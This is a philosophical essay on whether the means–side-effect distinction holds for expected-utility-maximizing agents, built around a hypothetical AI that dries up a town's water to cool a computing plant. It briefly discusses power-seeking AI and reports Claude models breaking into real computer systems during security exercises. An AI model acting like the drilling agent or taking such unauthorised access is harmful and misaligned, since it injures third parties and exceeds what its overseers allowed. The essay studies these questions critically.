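# Whether the means–side-effect distinction survives in expected-utility-maximizing agents

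## Means, side effects and agents that maximize expected utility

The means–side-effect distinction separates harm that an agent causes because the harm serves its purposes from harm that merely follows from what the agent does. Moral philosophers and criminal lawyers developed the distinction with human beings in mind, and it is disputed whether it also holds for expected-utility maximizers. Such an agent always picks the available plan whose possible outcomes have the highest probability-weighted total value. Because that total combines everything a plan leads to, it is not obvious how to separate the results the agent wants from those it merely accepts.

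An *end* is an outcome the agent values for its own sake. A *means* is an outcome the agent brings about because it helps to produce an end. A *side effect* is an outcome of the agent's plan that is neither an end nor a means. Harm is *sought* if it is an end or a means, and *incidental* if it is a side effect, even if the agent was certain it would occur.

Philosophers usually introduce the distinction with two bombers. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, a terror bomber kills civilians in order to weaken the enemy's resolve, while a tactical bomber attacks a military target, such as a munitions factory, and foresees that the bombs will also kill civilians. Suppose both raids would kill the same number of civilians with equal certainty, and both pilots aim to win the war. The terror bomber's plan depends on the deaths, so if the civilians escaped in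 time, morale would hold and the raid would fail. The tactical bomber could be relieved if the civilians escaped, because the raid would still destroy the factory.

The doctrine of double effect is the moral view that harm caused as a means is harder to justify than equal harm caused as a foreseen side effect. It is usually traced to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that a person may kill an attacker in self-defence if the aim is to save one's own life and the force is no more than necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces four conditions that Joseph Mangan set out in 1949: the action must be good or indifferent in itself; the agent must intend the good effect and not the bad one; the bad effect must not be the means to the good one; and there must be a proportionately grave reason for permitting the bad effect. Traditional Catholic versions absolutely forbid killing the innocent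 as a means, while secular versions only demand a stronger justification for it. An older edition of the encyclopedia's *Doctrine of Double Effect* entry adds that nearly everyone already condemns harming people as an end, so the doctrine is distinctive only in what it says about means.

### Expected utility

Expected utility theory is an account of how to choose when the results of an act are uncertain. Each possible outcome gets a number, its utility, which measures how far the agent prefers it to the alternatives. The expected utility of an act *A* is the average of these numbers, weighted by how likely each outcome is if the agent chooses *A*:

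$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

Here *P_A(o)* is the probability of outcome *o* given the act, *U(o)* is its utility, and the sum runs over all the outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. With the umbrella, the walker is dry but encumbered whether or not it rains, which has a utility of 5. Without it, the walker gets wet if it rains, which has a utility of 0, and otherwise stays dry and unencumbered, which has a utility of 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so a maximizer takes it.

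Expected utility theory constrains how an agent's preferences fit together but leaves their content open, so a maximizer may give great weight to the people its plans affect, or none. Utility is not money, and it need not be selfish. A parent who would die to save a child has a utility function, just as a miser does. The agent also need not represent its utilities as numbers. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that any agent whose preferences over gambles meet four consistency conditions can be described as maximizing expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out this result in detail.

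The means–side-effect question depends most on what the utilities are assigned to. In the umbrella case, the 5 is assigned to being dry and encumbered together, and being dry has no separate utility. *Decision Theory* presents this as a requirement of one leading version of the theory, Leonard Savage's, in which outcomes have to be "maximally specific in every way that matters for their evaluation". If lemonade is better on hot days than on cold ones, "I drink lemonade" is not specific enough to be an outcome, and "I drink lemonade in hot weather" comes closer. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) uses the same convention and assigns utility to whole "worlds", not to single features of them.

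In expected utility theory, an agent values its acts as means to outcomes and values the outcomes for themselves. But this means–end relation holds only between an act and a whole outcome. A death or a drought is one part of an outcome, and the formula doesn't identify which part the agent acted to bring about. The argument that ranking whole outcomes erases the means–side-effect distinction starts from this fact.

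Describing how the parts of an outcome depend on one another also requires a causal model, which is a set of variables with equations or arrows showing which variables influence which. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner illustrate this with the trolley problem, in which a bystander can pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley from a track with five people on it to a track with one. Let *A* be 1 if the bystander pulls the lever, *O₁* be 1 if the five die, and *O₂* be 1 if the one dies, with each variable 0 otherwise. The equations are *O₁ = 1 − A* and *O₂ = A*. The model lets one replace a single equation and work out what else would change. If *O₂ = A* is replaced with *O₂ = 0*, so that the one person survives whether or not the lever is pulled, pulling the lever still saves the five. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore treat the one death as an unintended side effect of saving the five.

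The same distinction can be shown more simply with arrows in a causal diagram. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. One arrow runs from the fire to the payout and another from the payout to Bob's utility. There is also an arrow from the fire to the car, but none from the car to Bob's utility. A side effect can still have an arrow to the agent's utility if the agent minds it. For a tactical bomber who grieves for the dead civilians, an arrow with a minus sign runs from their deaths to his utility. The deaths are still a side effect, because he does not bring them about to further his aim.

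### The drilling agent

Consider an AI agent that runs a computing plant. Its utility is 100 if the plant has enough cooling water and nobody shuts the plant down, and 0 otherwise, minus whatever it spends. The agent can drill wells, which costs 10 and dries up a nearby town's water supply. It can build a pipeline from a distant reservoir, which costs 20 and harms nobody. Or it can do nothing, which costs nothing but leaves the plant without cooling, so its utility is 0. Harm to the town doesn't affect the agent's utility. The agent knows all of this for certain, and in this basic version nobody is trying to shut the plant down.

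| Plan | Earned | Cost | Town's water | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drill wells | 100 | 10 | Dries up | 90 |
| Build pipeline | 100 | 20 | Unaffected | 80 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | Unaffected | 0 |

Because every result is certain, each option's expected utility is its total in the last column, and the agent drills. If results were uncertain, the agent would weight their utilities by their probabilities. For example, if the wells had only an 85 per cent chance of yielding enough water, drilling would have an expected utility of 0.85 × 100 − 10 = 75, and the agent would build the pipeline.

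In the causal model, the choice of plan determines whether the plant has cooling, how much the agent spends, and whether the town has water. Cooling and spending have arrows to the agent's utility, as would a shutdown if anyone threatened one, but the drought does not. In this respect the agent is more like Bob than the tactical bomber, because it does not even count the harm against a plan.

The question is then the following. Does anything about this agent make the drought incidental and not sought?

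Groundwater cools the plant, and the town's dry taps contribute nothing to the cooling, so the drought seems incidental. Yet the agent foresaw the drought with certainty and chose the outcome that included it over another, available for 10 units more, in which the town kept its water. The total of 90 belongs to the whole outcome, including the drought. Anyone who says that the agent aimed at the cooling and merely accepted the drought needs to identify a feature of the agent that makes this true, whether in its utility function, its model of the world or the way it arrives at plans. Otherwise "incidental" may only be a description that sympathetic observers have added to a ranking that does not contain it. Formal tests of intention look for such a feature in what the agent would choose if its choice no longer affected whether the drought happened.

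The agent clearly intended to drill. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner distinguish intending an action from intending an outcome, and on their definition an agent intends an action if it had an alternative and no alternative had higher expected utility. Drilling meets both conditions. The open question is whether one of the results of drilling was a means or a side effect.

The answer does not depend on consciousness either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) stresses that an optimization procedure can rank actions without anything like human motivation, and it distinguishes goal-directed behaviour from conscious intention. For the drilling agent, "sought" describes the role an outcome plays in selecting the plan. Two of the paper's cautions also apply here. This kind of reasoning covers only systems that are usefully modelled as having an objective, and a trained policy may differ a good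 deal from the ideal maximizer.

### Why the answer might change the remedy

People who study catastrophic risk from AI have a practical reason to want an answer. Much of their work concerns misaligned systems, whose goals differ from those of the people they affect. One way such a system could cause a catastrophe is by acquiring power and resources at humanity's expense. It might do this almost whatever its final goal, because power and resources help with a wide range of goals. Theorists call this idea instrumental convergence. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) quotes the view that power-seeking AIs with goals separate from ours are "uniquely adversarial", and warns that such systems may try to steal resources from people.

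But large-scale harm may not require an adversary. *Misalignment or misuse* (2025) notes that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell argued in 2021 for catastrophic risks from misalignment without relying on instrumental convergence. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity*, an optimization process may favour damaging actions because its decision criterion does not adequately account for the damage. The drilling agent is a small example. Something similar happened in practice when Anthropic's Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. In a 2026 assessment, Anthropic attributed these incidents partly to recklessness, meaning a willingness to take harmful actions in narrow pursuit of a task, and found no goals beyond the assigned task.

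Suppose that the regional government starts trucking water into the town. The drilling agent has no reason to interfere, because it loses nothing when the town has water. An agent that needed the town to be dry would have a reason to stop the trucks and, if somebody capped the wells, to look for another way of producing the drought. A subsidy of a little more than 10 for the pipeline is enough to make the drilling agent switch, after which the town is safe from it. If an agent profited from the drought, the subsidy would have to exceed that profit too. Relief and modest incentives therefore look promising against harm that an agent does not need, but much less so against harm that it does. This is a reason to want the distinction, but it doesn't prove that the distinction exists in a maximizer. The first kind of agent may also still be dangerous, since the town loses its water either way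 if nobody sends the trucks.

### Whether there is a fact and whether it matters morally

A person can think the drought is incidental without thinking that this makes the drilling any less bad. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some opponents of double effect deny that the difference between intended and merely foreseen consequences ever has moral significance. They can agree that the two bombers have different plans and still judge the raids alike, since the raids kill the same number of people. A person can also consistently accept the doctrine for human beings and doubt that a pure maximizer has means and side effects in the sense the doctrine requires.

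The drilling is wrong on any plausible version of double effect, even if the drought is classified as a side effect rather than a means. A doctor who treats kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine is not excused because the death was a side effect, since treating kidney stones is not nearly a grave enough reason to permit a death. The *New Catholic Encyclopedia*'s version of the four conditions also requires an agent to attain the good effect without the bad one if it can. The drilling agent could have done so, because the pipeline was available and left 80 of the 90 units intact.

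There is also evidence that moral judgement influences the classification itself. Experiments by Joshua Knobe, published in 2003 and 2006, showed that people are more likely to say that someone caused a result intentionally when they disapprove of the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who diverts a trolley onto a workman to spare a rare wildflower. Many people may feel inclined to say that this person intended the workman's death, though they would not say so of a bystander who diverts the trolley to save five lives, even though diverting the trolley causes the death in the same way in both cases.

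An agent that empties a town's taps to save 10 units provokes the same reaction, so the strong feeling that it "meant" to do so is weak evidence about how it chose. Supposing that the wells drain a disused pond instead partly corrects for this. The agent's plans, its totals and the arrows in its causal model stay the same, so whatever determines whether it sought the loss of the pond must give the same answer for the loss of the town's water.

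## The argument that ranking whole outcomes erases the line

An agent that ranks whole outcomes seems to choose everything in the outcome it ranks highest. Philosophers of action have developed this thought into an argument that applies to humans as well as maximizers. Some call it the package-deal problem, because anyone who picks a plan also picks whatever they expect to come with it. The first premise is that if a rational agent weighs a significant effect of an option and then chooses that option, its decision includes the effect. The second is that an agent intends whatever it decides on. It follows that a rational agent intends every significant effect it foresaw and weighed of the option it chooses. Henry Sidgwick had already held that people intend all the consequences they foresee, but the modern argument derives its conclusion from claims about how decisions work.

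Rozeboom (2015), in *Side Effects and the Structure of Deliberation*, presents the problem as three plausible claims that cannot all be true:

- *Rational Side Effects*: a fully rational agent can foresee an important side effect of its action without intending it.
- *Holistic Decisions*: if a fully rational agent considers an important side effect in the deliberation that leads it to act, it decides to bring about that side effect.
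- *Decision-to-Intention*: an agent intends whatever it decides to do.

One can argue for erasing the line by keeping the last two claims and giving up Rational Side Effects, but Rozeboom treats that as a last resort. People who debate double effect assume that a person can foresee a harm without intending it and still be rational. If nobody could, opponents of the doctrine could dismiss it at once as a rule that only irrational people satisfy.

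*Contrastive Intentions* (Peet 2023) illustrates the conflict with the case of Ben, whom a billionaire pays to pump poisonous gas into a house. The payment depends only on whether gas fills the house. Ben learns that a family is inside and doesn't want to kill them, but he keeps pumping for the money. Most people deny that Ben intended to kill the family. Yet he knew that the gas would kill them and considered this before continuing. Holistic Decisions therefore implies that he decided to kill them, and Decision-to-Intention implies that he intended to.

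### Why a decision might include everything

Rozeboom's argument for Holistic Decisions starts with a father who realizes that he can't both collect his child from school and get to a job interview. He decides to go to the interview, but the choice makes him uncomfortable, so he only predicts that he will leave the child at school and never decides to. Rozeboom thinks this decision is defective because it doesn't settle what the father was deliberating about. While he was undecided, he was not yet willing to accept the drawbacks of either option, and believing that a drawback will occur does not make him willing to accept it. If belief were enough, discovering a serious drawback after a decision could never reopen the question, because discovering it means coming to believe in it. To settle the matter, the father has to decide both to go to the interview and to leave the child at school.

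This argument does not apply directly to a maximizer, which has no discomfort to overcome. Michael Bratman's argument for a similar conclusion, in his 1987 book on intention and planning, fits better. Bratman warns against a strategy he calls "Divide and Ignore", in which a person notices an option's drawbacks but never considers how they bear on the choice as a whole. Peet explains that someone who deliberates this way may lose track of the total utility an act is likely to produce. A maximizer cannot make this mistake, because it chooses by that total, so it seems to satisfy Holistic Decisions by definition.

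But this reasoning has a gap. Rozeboom points out that an agent can avoid Divide and Ignore by forming a complete *belief* about an option's effects and then deciding on something narrower. The expected-utility formula guarantees that the drilling agent's evaluation covers everything the agent values, but it doesn't settle whether the agent decides only to drill or decides to drill and dry up the town. To erase the line, the argument also needs the claim that choosing an option by its total means choosing everything counted in that total.

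Another difficulty is that Holistic Decisions covers only "important" side effects, and the drought isn't important to the drilling agent because it makes no difference to the agent's utility. If outcomes only have to be as specific as Savage requires, the agent's outcomes need not include the town. The argument would then show that an agent that minds the drought and drills anyway intends it, but not that an indifferent agent does. A defender can avoid this odd result by treating outcomes as complete worlds, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do.

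To put the argument at its strongest, suppose the regional government fines the plant 5 for the drought. Drilling then has a utility of 100 − 10 − 5 = 85, which is still more than the pipeline's 80. The agent now weighs the drought and drills anyway, much as Ben weighs the deaths and keeps pumping.

Decision-to-Intention has strong independent support. Many philosophers hold that deciding to do something is the same as forming an intention to do it. Peet argues that intention results from deliberation about action, just as belief results from deliberation about the facts, and that it is hard to make sense of a request to decide to do something without intending to do it.

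### Three ways out

Gilbert Harman (1986) and Stewart Goetz (1995) both reject Holistic Decisions, but for different reasons. Although a maximizer chooses by a total that already includes the side effects, only Harman's reason clearly fails for it.

According to Rozeboom, Harman holds that a decision should contain an end and the means to it, while side effects can stay among the agent's beliefs, because a larger decision would use more of the agent's limited mental resources for no benefit. In *Notes on Practical Reasoning*, Harman (2011) similarly argues that it is not rational to clutter one's mind with the implications of what one believes, because inference takes time and uses limited resources. An ideal maximizer has no such limits and can keep track of any number of consequences, so the need to save resources gives it no reason to leave the drought out of its decision. Real machines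 do have limited memory and computing time, but then those limits, rather than maximizing, would separate means from side effects.

Goetz thinks that a decision includes only those features of an action that the agent takes to count in its favour, because only those can explain why the agent decided as it did. This reason doesn't depend on scarcity. A fine of 5 doesn't count in favour of drilling, so on this view the drought isn't part of the agent's decision. Rozeboom objects that a decision concludes a deliberation and so has to reflect everything the agent considered. But he says this because a person like the father must become willing to accept a downside, and a maximizer is never unwilling in the first place. Goetz's reply may therefore work better for a maximizer than for a human being, provided that a total can be divided into considerations for and against.

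Bratman accepts Holistic Decisions but denies that an agent intends everything it decides on. He thinks that people build up a whole scenario for each option as they deliberate, side effects included, and then decide on one of these scenarios. They may intend only part of it, because their standing policies may conflict with intending the rest. For instance, if Ben has a policy against killing innocent people, he would not intend the deaths. Peet doubts that this makes Ben consistent, since Ben still knowingly acts against his own policy. Rozeboom objects that an agent without a relevant policy would have no reason to intend only part of the scenario. The drilling agent has only a utility function and no policies, so on Bratman's account it might well intend the drought.

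Bratman's reply also requires intentions to be more than beliefs and desires. In his theory, intentions have distinctive roles in planning that a foreseen side effect need not have. Bratman (1992) contrasts this with a reductive approach, on which intention consists only of relations between actions, desires and beliefs. An agent that recalculates expected utilities at every step and stores no plans fits the reductive approach. It has no separate state of intention that could be narrower than its decision. The traditional theory of rational choice does not supply one either. According to MacIntosh (2022), that theory counts intentions as rational if and only if they are intentions to do utility-maximizing acts. This criterion covers the drilling but not its results.

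Bratman's solution therefore doesn't work for a bare maximizer, though it may work for one that forms plans and keeps to them. But the same fact weakens the case for erasing the line. If a bare maximizer has no intentions beyond its beliefs and utilities, Decision-to-Intention can't add anything to what those beliefs and utilities already settle. Whether the agent intends the drought has to depend on the drought's role in them.

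Rozeboom also rejects Decision-to-Intention, but he derives decisions and intentions from a common source. He describes a worker considering whether to ask for the Fourth of July off to watch her son march in a parade. To deliberate about this, she has to give the request an end, which is to see the parade. She may notice that the request would also distract her supervisor from her colleagues' poor performance. She may even want that, and still regard it as a happy side effect rather than her end.

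Rozeboom concludes that a deliberating agent has a conditional intention for each option: to do *A* in order to promote *E*, if it decides to do *A*. When the worker decides to ask, she meets that condition, and her intention becomes unconditional without becoming any broader. Her decision is broader because it also includes the drawbacks and side effects she weighed. Her decision and her intention therefore always overlap, but they usually aren't identical.

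This account fits a bare maximizer badly. The expected-utility formula scores an option without assigning it an end, so "drill in order to cool the plant" need not appear in the agent's reasoning. Rozeboom also has to explain why conditional intentions don't expand to include side effects. He again appeals to economy, arguing that an agent that intended a side effect would have to keep track of the means to it. Peet replies that accepting a side effect may be just as demanding as intending it, and keeps both premises by making intentions relative to alternatives. The extra work would not matter anyway for an agent with unlimited resources. Rozeboom's account would suit a system that starts from a goal and searches for ways to reach it, because that system gives each option an end before scoring it.

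### A sum still has terms

Goetz's principle requires only that consequences can count for or against an option. A maximizer's utility function contains this information even though it assigns numbers to whole outcomes. Let *o* be the outcome of drilling, and let *o′* be the same outcome without the drought and without anything that the drought brings about. The contribution of the drought is then

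$$U(o) - U(o')$$

No available plan leads to *o′*, but the agent's utility function still gives it a value. With the fine, *U(o)* is 85 and *U(o′)* is 90, so the drought contributes −5. In the original case, where nobody fines the plant, both are 90 and the drought contributes nothing. If the plant instead also sold bottled water and earned an extra 5 when the town's taps ran dry, the drought would contribute +5.

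| Effect of the drought on the plant | Contribution | Utility of drilling | Utility of pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine of 5 | −5 | 85 | 80 |
| None | 0 | 90 | 80 |
| Extra sales of 5 | +5 | 95 | 80 |

The agent drills in every case, so its choice alone does not show how the drought affects its decision. The drought can be the agent's reason for drilling only when it brings extra sales. With the fine, the agent drills in spite of the drought, and in the original case the drought does not affect the ranking. These differences are compatible with evaluating each outcome as a whole, just as a shopkeeper can judge a year by its total profit and still know that the rent reduced it.

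Sarah Paul challenged this kind of reply in 2011. According to Rozeboom, she argued that once an agent has taken a side effect into account, no principled line separates what belongs to its practical conclusion from what it merely believes will happen. Goetz's principle offers such a line, between considerations that favour the action and those that don't. A critic could answer that the fine also helps explain the agent's choice, since a fine of more than 10 would have made the agent build the pipeline. That is true, but the fine explains why drilling won by only 5, not why it won.

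A harm's contribution has to include what the harm leads to, because a means can be unwelcome in itself. Rozeboom notes that the foreseen downsides of an action often include undesirable means. A terror bomber might hate killing civilians, so that their deaths alone lower his utility by 3, but value the surrender those deaths will bring about at 100. If we remove the deaths and leave the surrender in place, the deaths appear to contribute −3. If we also remove the surrender, which depends on the deaths, their contribution is +97. Calculating the contribution therefore requires a causal model as well as a utility function.

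A positive contribution doesn't prove that the agent sought the harm. In the bottled-water case, drilling would still beat the pipeline without the extra sales, with a utility of 90. A human manager could regard those sales as a happy side effect, like the worker who is pleased to distract her supervisor. On Rozeboom's account, such a manager has not made the sales the end of drilling. But a bare maximizer adds every benefit to the total at full value, without making some benefits its ends and leaving others out.

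In *Strategic Bombing, Causal Beliefs, and Double Effect*, Di Nucci asks why only the terror bomber sets out to kill if both pilots have the same beliefs about what the civilian deaths will cause. Di Nucci argues that the standard example does not specify enough about the pilots' psychology. The problem is sharper for maximizers, because a tactical bomber who maximized expected utility and knew that the deaths would help to break the enemy's morale would have to count that benefit in favour of his raid. Dividing the total into terms thus works well for harms that bring an agent no gain, but when a harm brings a gain that the agent did not need, the sum alone does not settle whether the agent sought the harm.

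### The objection that intention doesn't affect permissibility

Jonathan Bennett denied that intention affects what an agent may do. He compared the states of mind of the terror bomber and the tactical bomber and found nothing that should make the terror bomber's worse. Both pilots would prefer to win without killing civilians. Both would also be glad to hear that many civilians had died, the terror bomber because the deaths will lower morale and the tactical bomber because they are evidence that his bombs hit the factory. And both use their skill to stay on a course that leads to the deaths.

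Judith Jarvis Thomson imagines a pilot who asks whether he may bomb a military facility next to a children's hospital. She thinks it would be absurd to tell him that this depends on whether he would be aiming at the facility or at the children, as though he could find out what he may do by examining his own intentions. In another of her examples, Alfred wants to hasten his dying wife's death and buys what he believes is poison, but it is actually the only cure for her illness. Thomson thinks he may surely give it to her.

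T. M. Scanlon argues that permissibility applies only to options an agent can choose between, and that people can't choose what to see as a reason. In his example, a woman hates a man but rescues him, only because his death would leave more campaign money to her political rival. Since the rescue is clearly permissible and she can't choose to have a better reason for it, Scanlon concludes that she may rescue him for a bad reason.

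McMahan (2009), in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, defends the relevance of intention against all three arguments from Thomson and Scanlon. A pilot who wants to act permissibly generally won't form an intention until he knows whether he may bomb, so nobody is advising him to look for one. But a terror bomber who already has his reason can ask whether he may bomb *for that reason*, and McMahan answers that he may not. Alfred's case depends on a false belief, and an act can be permissible given the facts but not given what the agent believes.

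In reply to Scanlon, McMahan says that people need only avoid acting for wrongful reasons, and that wanting to limit a rival's funds is not wrongful. He also describes a man who could easily save a stranger but would gain nothing by it and does not see her need as a reason to do it. If the man can't choose to see it as one, Scanlon's view seems to imply that he has no duty to save her, which McMahan considers absurd.

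These replies weaken the objection but do not prove that intention matters. McMahan's positive case relies heavily on widely shared judgements, especially that terrorism differs morally from a just war in which civilians also die. Markoč (2016), by contrast, agrees with Thomson and Scanlon in *It's Not the Thought that Counts* that intentions never in themselves make an act permissible or forbidden. Yet he finds the best-known arguments for this view flawed, including those about looking inward and choosing reasons. He thinks the strongest evidence for it is that attempts to justify the opposite view have failed.

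Even if the objection succeeds, it doesn't erase the line between means and side effects. Thomson's reply to the pilot describes two intentions the pilot could really have, even though it sounds absurd as moral advice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers who reject double effect, including Scanlon, still use intention to explain what is morally faulty in an agent's reasoning.

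Reibetanz, in *A Problem for the Doctrine of Double Effect*, reaches a similar position by considering a surgeon who declines to kill one patient for organs that would save five others, but only because a disapproving senior colleague is present and he wants a promotion. The surgeon regards the patient as a tool for his purposes, which reflects badly on his character, but most people would say it is still permissible for him to spare the patient. Reibetanz concludes that appealing to the agent's reasons may support double effect as a test of character but not as a criterion of wrong action.

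Intention also affects what an agent does when its plan goes wrong. If the terror bomber sees a civilian staggering out of the rubble, he has a reason to drop another bomb, while the tactical bomber may be glad. Bennett gave this little moral weight because double effect is meant to apply even when the deaths are certain, and then there are no survivors. The difference matters more in practice when the harm can still be relieved, as the drought can.

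## Testing what a maximizer intends by fixing one outcome

A bare maximizer has no intentions separate from its beliefs and utilities, but these determine both what it chooses and what it would choose if one result of its action were going to happen anyway. If the agent would then drop the action, it was acting at least partly for the sake of that result. Several formal definitions of intention start from this idea, and they apply to a maximizer as readily as to a person because they require no mental state beyond beliefs and utilities.

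Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner start with a naive definition of intention and then show where it fails. Under this definition, an agent intends an outcome if it would not have acted had the act made no difference to that outcome. In their example, Louis plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus, who is ahead of him in line for an inheritance, will have lunch with Sibella. Louis assigns a utility of 100 to Rufus's death, 0 to Sibella's death, and −200 to going to jail.

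Suppose Louis thinks he has a 10 per cent chance of going to jail. Bombing then has an expected utility of 100 − 0.1 × 200 = 80, compared with 0 for staying at home. If Rufus were about to die of a heart attack anyway, Louis would get 100 by staying at home, so he would not plant the bomb. If Sibella were about to die anyway, he would still plant it. By the naive test, Louis therefore intends to kill Rufus but not Sibella, which is the right answer.

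Now suppose Louis wants both Rufus and Sibella dead and values each death at 50. Bombing is still worth 80. If Rufus is about to die anyway, Louis gets 50 by staying at home and 80 by bombing, so he bombs. He also bombs if Sibella is about to die anyway. The naive test therefore implies that Louis intends neither death, even though the two deaths are all he gains from the bomb.

The test fails because either death alone would be worth the risk of jail. If the chance of jail were 30 per cent, one death alone would not be worth the risk, and the naive test would correctly imply that Louis intends both. But it is hard to believe that a lower risk of jail makes the killings less intentional.

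### Fixing a set of outcomes

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner repair the test by fixing several outcomes at once. They give every variable in some set the value it would have had if the agent had acted, suppose the agent does something else, and check whether the alternative is now at least as good. With both deaths fixed, Louis gets 100 by staying at home, more than the 80 he gets from bombing. He would get only 50 by staying at home if just one death were fixed. Louis therefore intends both deaths, because fixing them together removes his reason to plant the bomb and fixing either alone does not.

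To state this exactly, let *a* be the agent's action and let *R* be the reference set, which contains the alternatives to compare with *a*. Let *s* range over the situations the agent considers possible, each consisting of a causal model and a set of background facts. According to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, the agent *intends to affect* the variables in a set *O* by doing *a* if some set *O′* that contains *O* satisfies

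$$\sum_{s}\Pr(s)\,U(w_{s,a}) \;\le\; \max_{a' \in R}\;\sum_{s}\Pr(s)\,U\big(w_{s,\,a',\,O' \leftarrow O'_a}\big)$$

and no smaller set inside *O′* satisfies it.

The left side is the expected utility of *a*, where *w* with subscripts *s* and *a* is the complete world that results from doing *a* in situation *s*. On the right, the agent does *a′* instead, but the variables in *O′* take the values that *a* would have given them, and anything that depends on those variables changes with them. The inequality means that, with these values fixed, some alternative is at least as good as *a*.

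The condition about smaller sets excludes irrelevant outcomes. When Louis wants only Rufus dead, fixing both deaths removes his reason to plant the bomb, but so does fixing Rufus's death alone, so Sibella's death is excluded. The empty set also counts as a smaller set, so *a* must be strictly better than every alternative in *R* before anything is fixed.

### The drilling agent again

Drilling is worth 90 to the agent that runs the computing plant. The table shows what the two alternatives are worth when different results are held as they would be if the agent drilled.

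| Result held fixed | Pipeline | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 0 |
| Cost of 10 | 90 | −10 |
| Cooling | 80 | 100 |
| Drought | 80 | 0 |

An alternative matches drilling when its value reaches 90. Fixing the cost at 10 is enough to make the pipeline match drilling, because the pipeline would then be worth 100 − 10 = 90. Doing nothing would match drilling if only the cooling were fixed, because the agent would then get its cooling for free. The cost and the cooling each form a minimal set, so the agent intends both to keep its costs down and to cool the plant.

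The drought is in neither set, and it can't be in any other minimal set, because the agent's utility does not depend on it. If a set that includes the drought makes an alternative as good as drilling, the same set without the drought does too. We can therefore show from the utility function and the causal model alone that the drought is incidental.

*Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) describes a similar problem in formal logics of intention, some of which imply that anyone who intends one thing also intends whatever necessarily follows from it. The outcome-fixing test doesn't imply this, since the agent intends to drill without intending the drought that always follows drilling in its model.

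The test also works for means that an agent dislikes. The terror bomber loses 3 from the civilian deaths and gains 100 from the surrender they bring about, so his raid is worth 97. If the civilians were going to die anyway, the surrender would follow and staying on the ground would also be worth 97. He would have no reason to fly, so he intends the deaths. Suppose a tactical bomber gains 100 from destroying the factory and also loses 3 from the deaths. If the civilians were going to die anyway, flying would still be worth 97 and staying on the ground would be worth −3. He would still fly, so he intends only the destruction of the factory.

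The bottled-water case is harder. The drought brings the plant an extra 5 in sales, so drilling is worth 95. The pipeline is worth 90 with the cost fixed, 85 with the drought fixed, and 100 − 10 + 5 = 95 with both fixed. It matches drilling only when both are fixed, so the cost and the drought together form a minimal set, and the agent intends the drought, at least when the pipeline is among the alternatives.

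Under this verdict, nothing a bare maximizer welcomes can be a mere side effect, not even the sales, though the agent would have drilled without them. Louis's case gives the verdict some support. He would have planted the bomb for either death alone, but that hardly shows that he intended only one of them, or neither.

### Blame without intention

Even if the drought is incidental, the agent may be to blame for it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define a separate *degree of blameworthiness* that does not depend on intention. It starts with how much more likely the action made the outcome than an alternative would have, and it falls if the alternative would have cost the agent more:

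$$\text{blame} = \big(P_a - P_{a'}\big)\times\frac{N - \text{extra cost of } a'}{N}$$

Here *P* is the probability of the outcome under each action. If the action did not make the outcome more likely than the alternative would have, the blame is 0. *N* is a number larger than the cost of any action, and the larger it is, the less the extra cost of the alternative reduces the blame. The drought is certain if the agent drills and impossible if it builds the pipeline, which costs 10 more. If *N* is 100, the agent's blame for drilling, relative to building the pipeline, is 1 × 90/100 = 0.9.

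*Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023), which compares its account with Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's, also describes responsibility in terms of causing an outcome and having some form of awareness of its possible moral consequences. The drilling agent caused the drought and foresaw it.

### Particular outcomes in particular situations

An agent can intend to affect a variable without intending the value it ends up with. In an example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, a doctor operates on a patient with lung cancer, knowing the operation is dangerous, and the patient dies. The doctor intended to affect whether the patient lived but did not intend the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add a second definition. An agent *intends to bring about* a value of a variable if it intends to affect the variable, considers that value a possible result of its action, and expects no other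 possible value to be better. When the outcome is unlikely, they think "hopes" is often the better word, since it would be odd to say that someone who buys a lottery ticket intends to win five million dollars.

Ward and colleagues find two faults in this second definition. It can imply that an agent intends an outcome the agent cannot influence, and it can miss an outcome that was the agent's reason for acting if a better outcome was possible.

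Their example shows both faults. An algorithm recommends videos and gains utility when the user watches them. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app still running. This is the best possible result for the algorithm, but its recommendations can't cause it. On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the algorithm intends the user to watch only when the user is asleep. It does not intend the ordinary watching that it chose the videos to produce.

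Ward and colleagues avoid this by fixing outcomes only in particular *settings*, where a setting is one complete way the background facts could turn out. Let π be the agent's policy, meaning its rule for what to do given what it observes, and let π̂ be an alternative policy from the reference set. The agent intentionally causes the outcome of *O* in a given setting if there is a set of variables *Y* that contains *O*, together with a collection *W* of settings for each variable, such that

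$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}\big[U_{Y_\pi \mid W}\big]$$

On the right, the agent follows the alternative policy, but in the settings that *W* lists for a variable in *Y*, that variable keeps the value it would have had under π. In all other settings, it responds to the alternative policy as usual. The setting in question must be on the list for *O*, and neither *Y* nor any list may contain more than it needs.

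Suppose that storms sometimes fill the computing plant's tanks whether or not the agent drills. Fixing the cooling in stormy settings changes nothing, because the plant would have been cooled anyway, so a minimal list leaves those settings out. The agent therefore intentionally causes the cooling only when there is no storm. The minimal list in the other example leaves out the sleeping user for the same reason.

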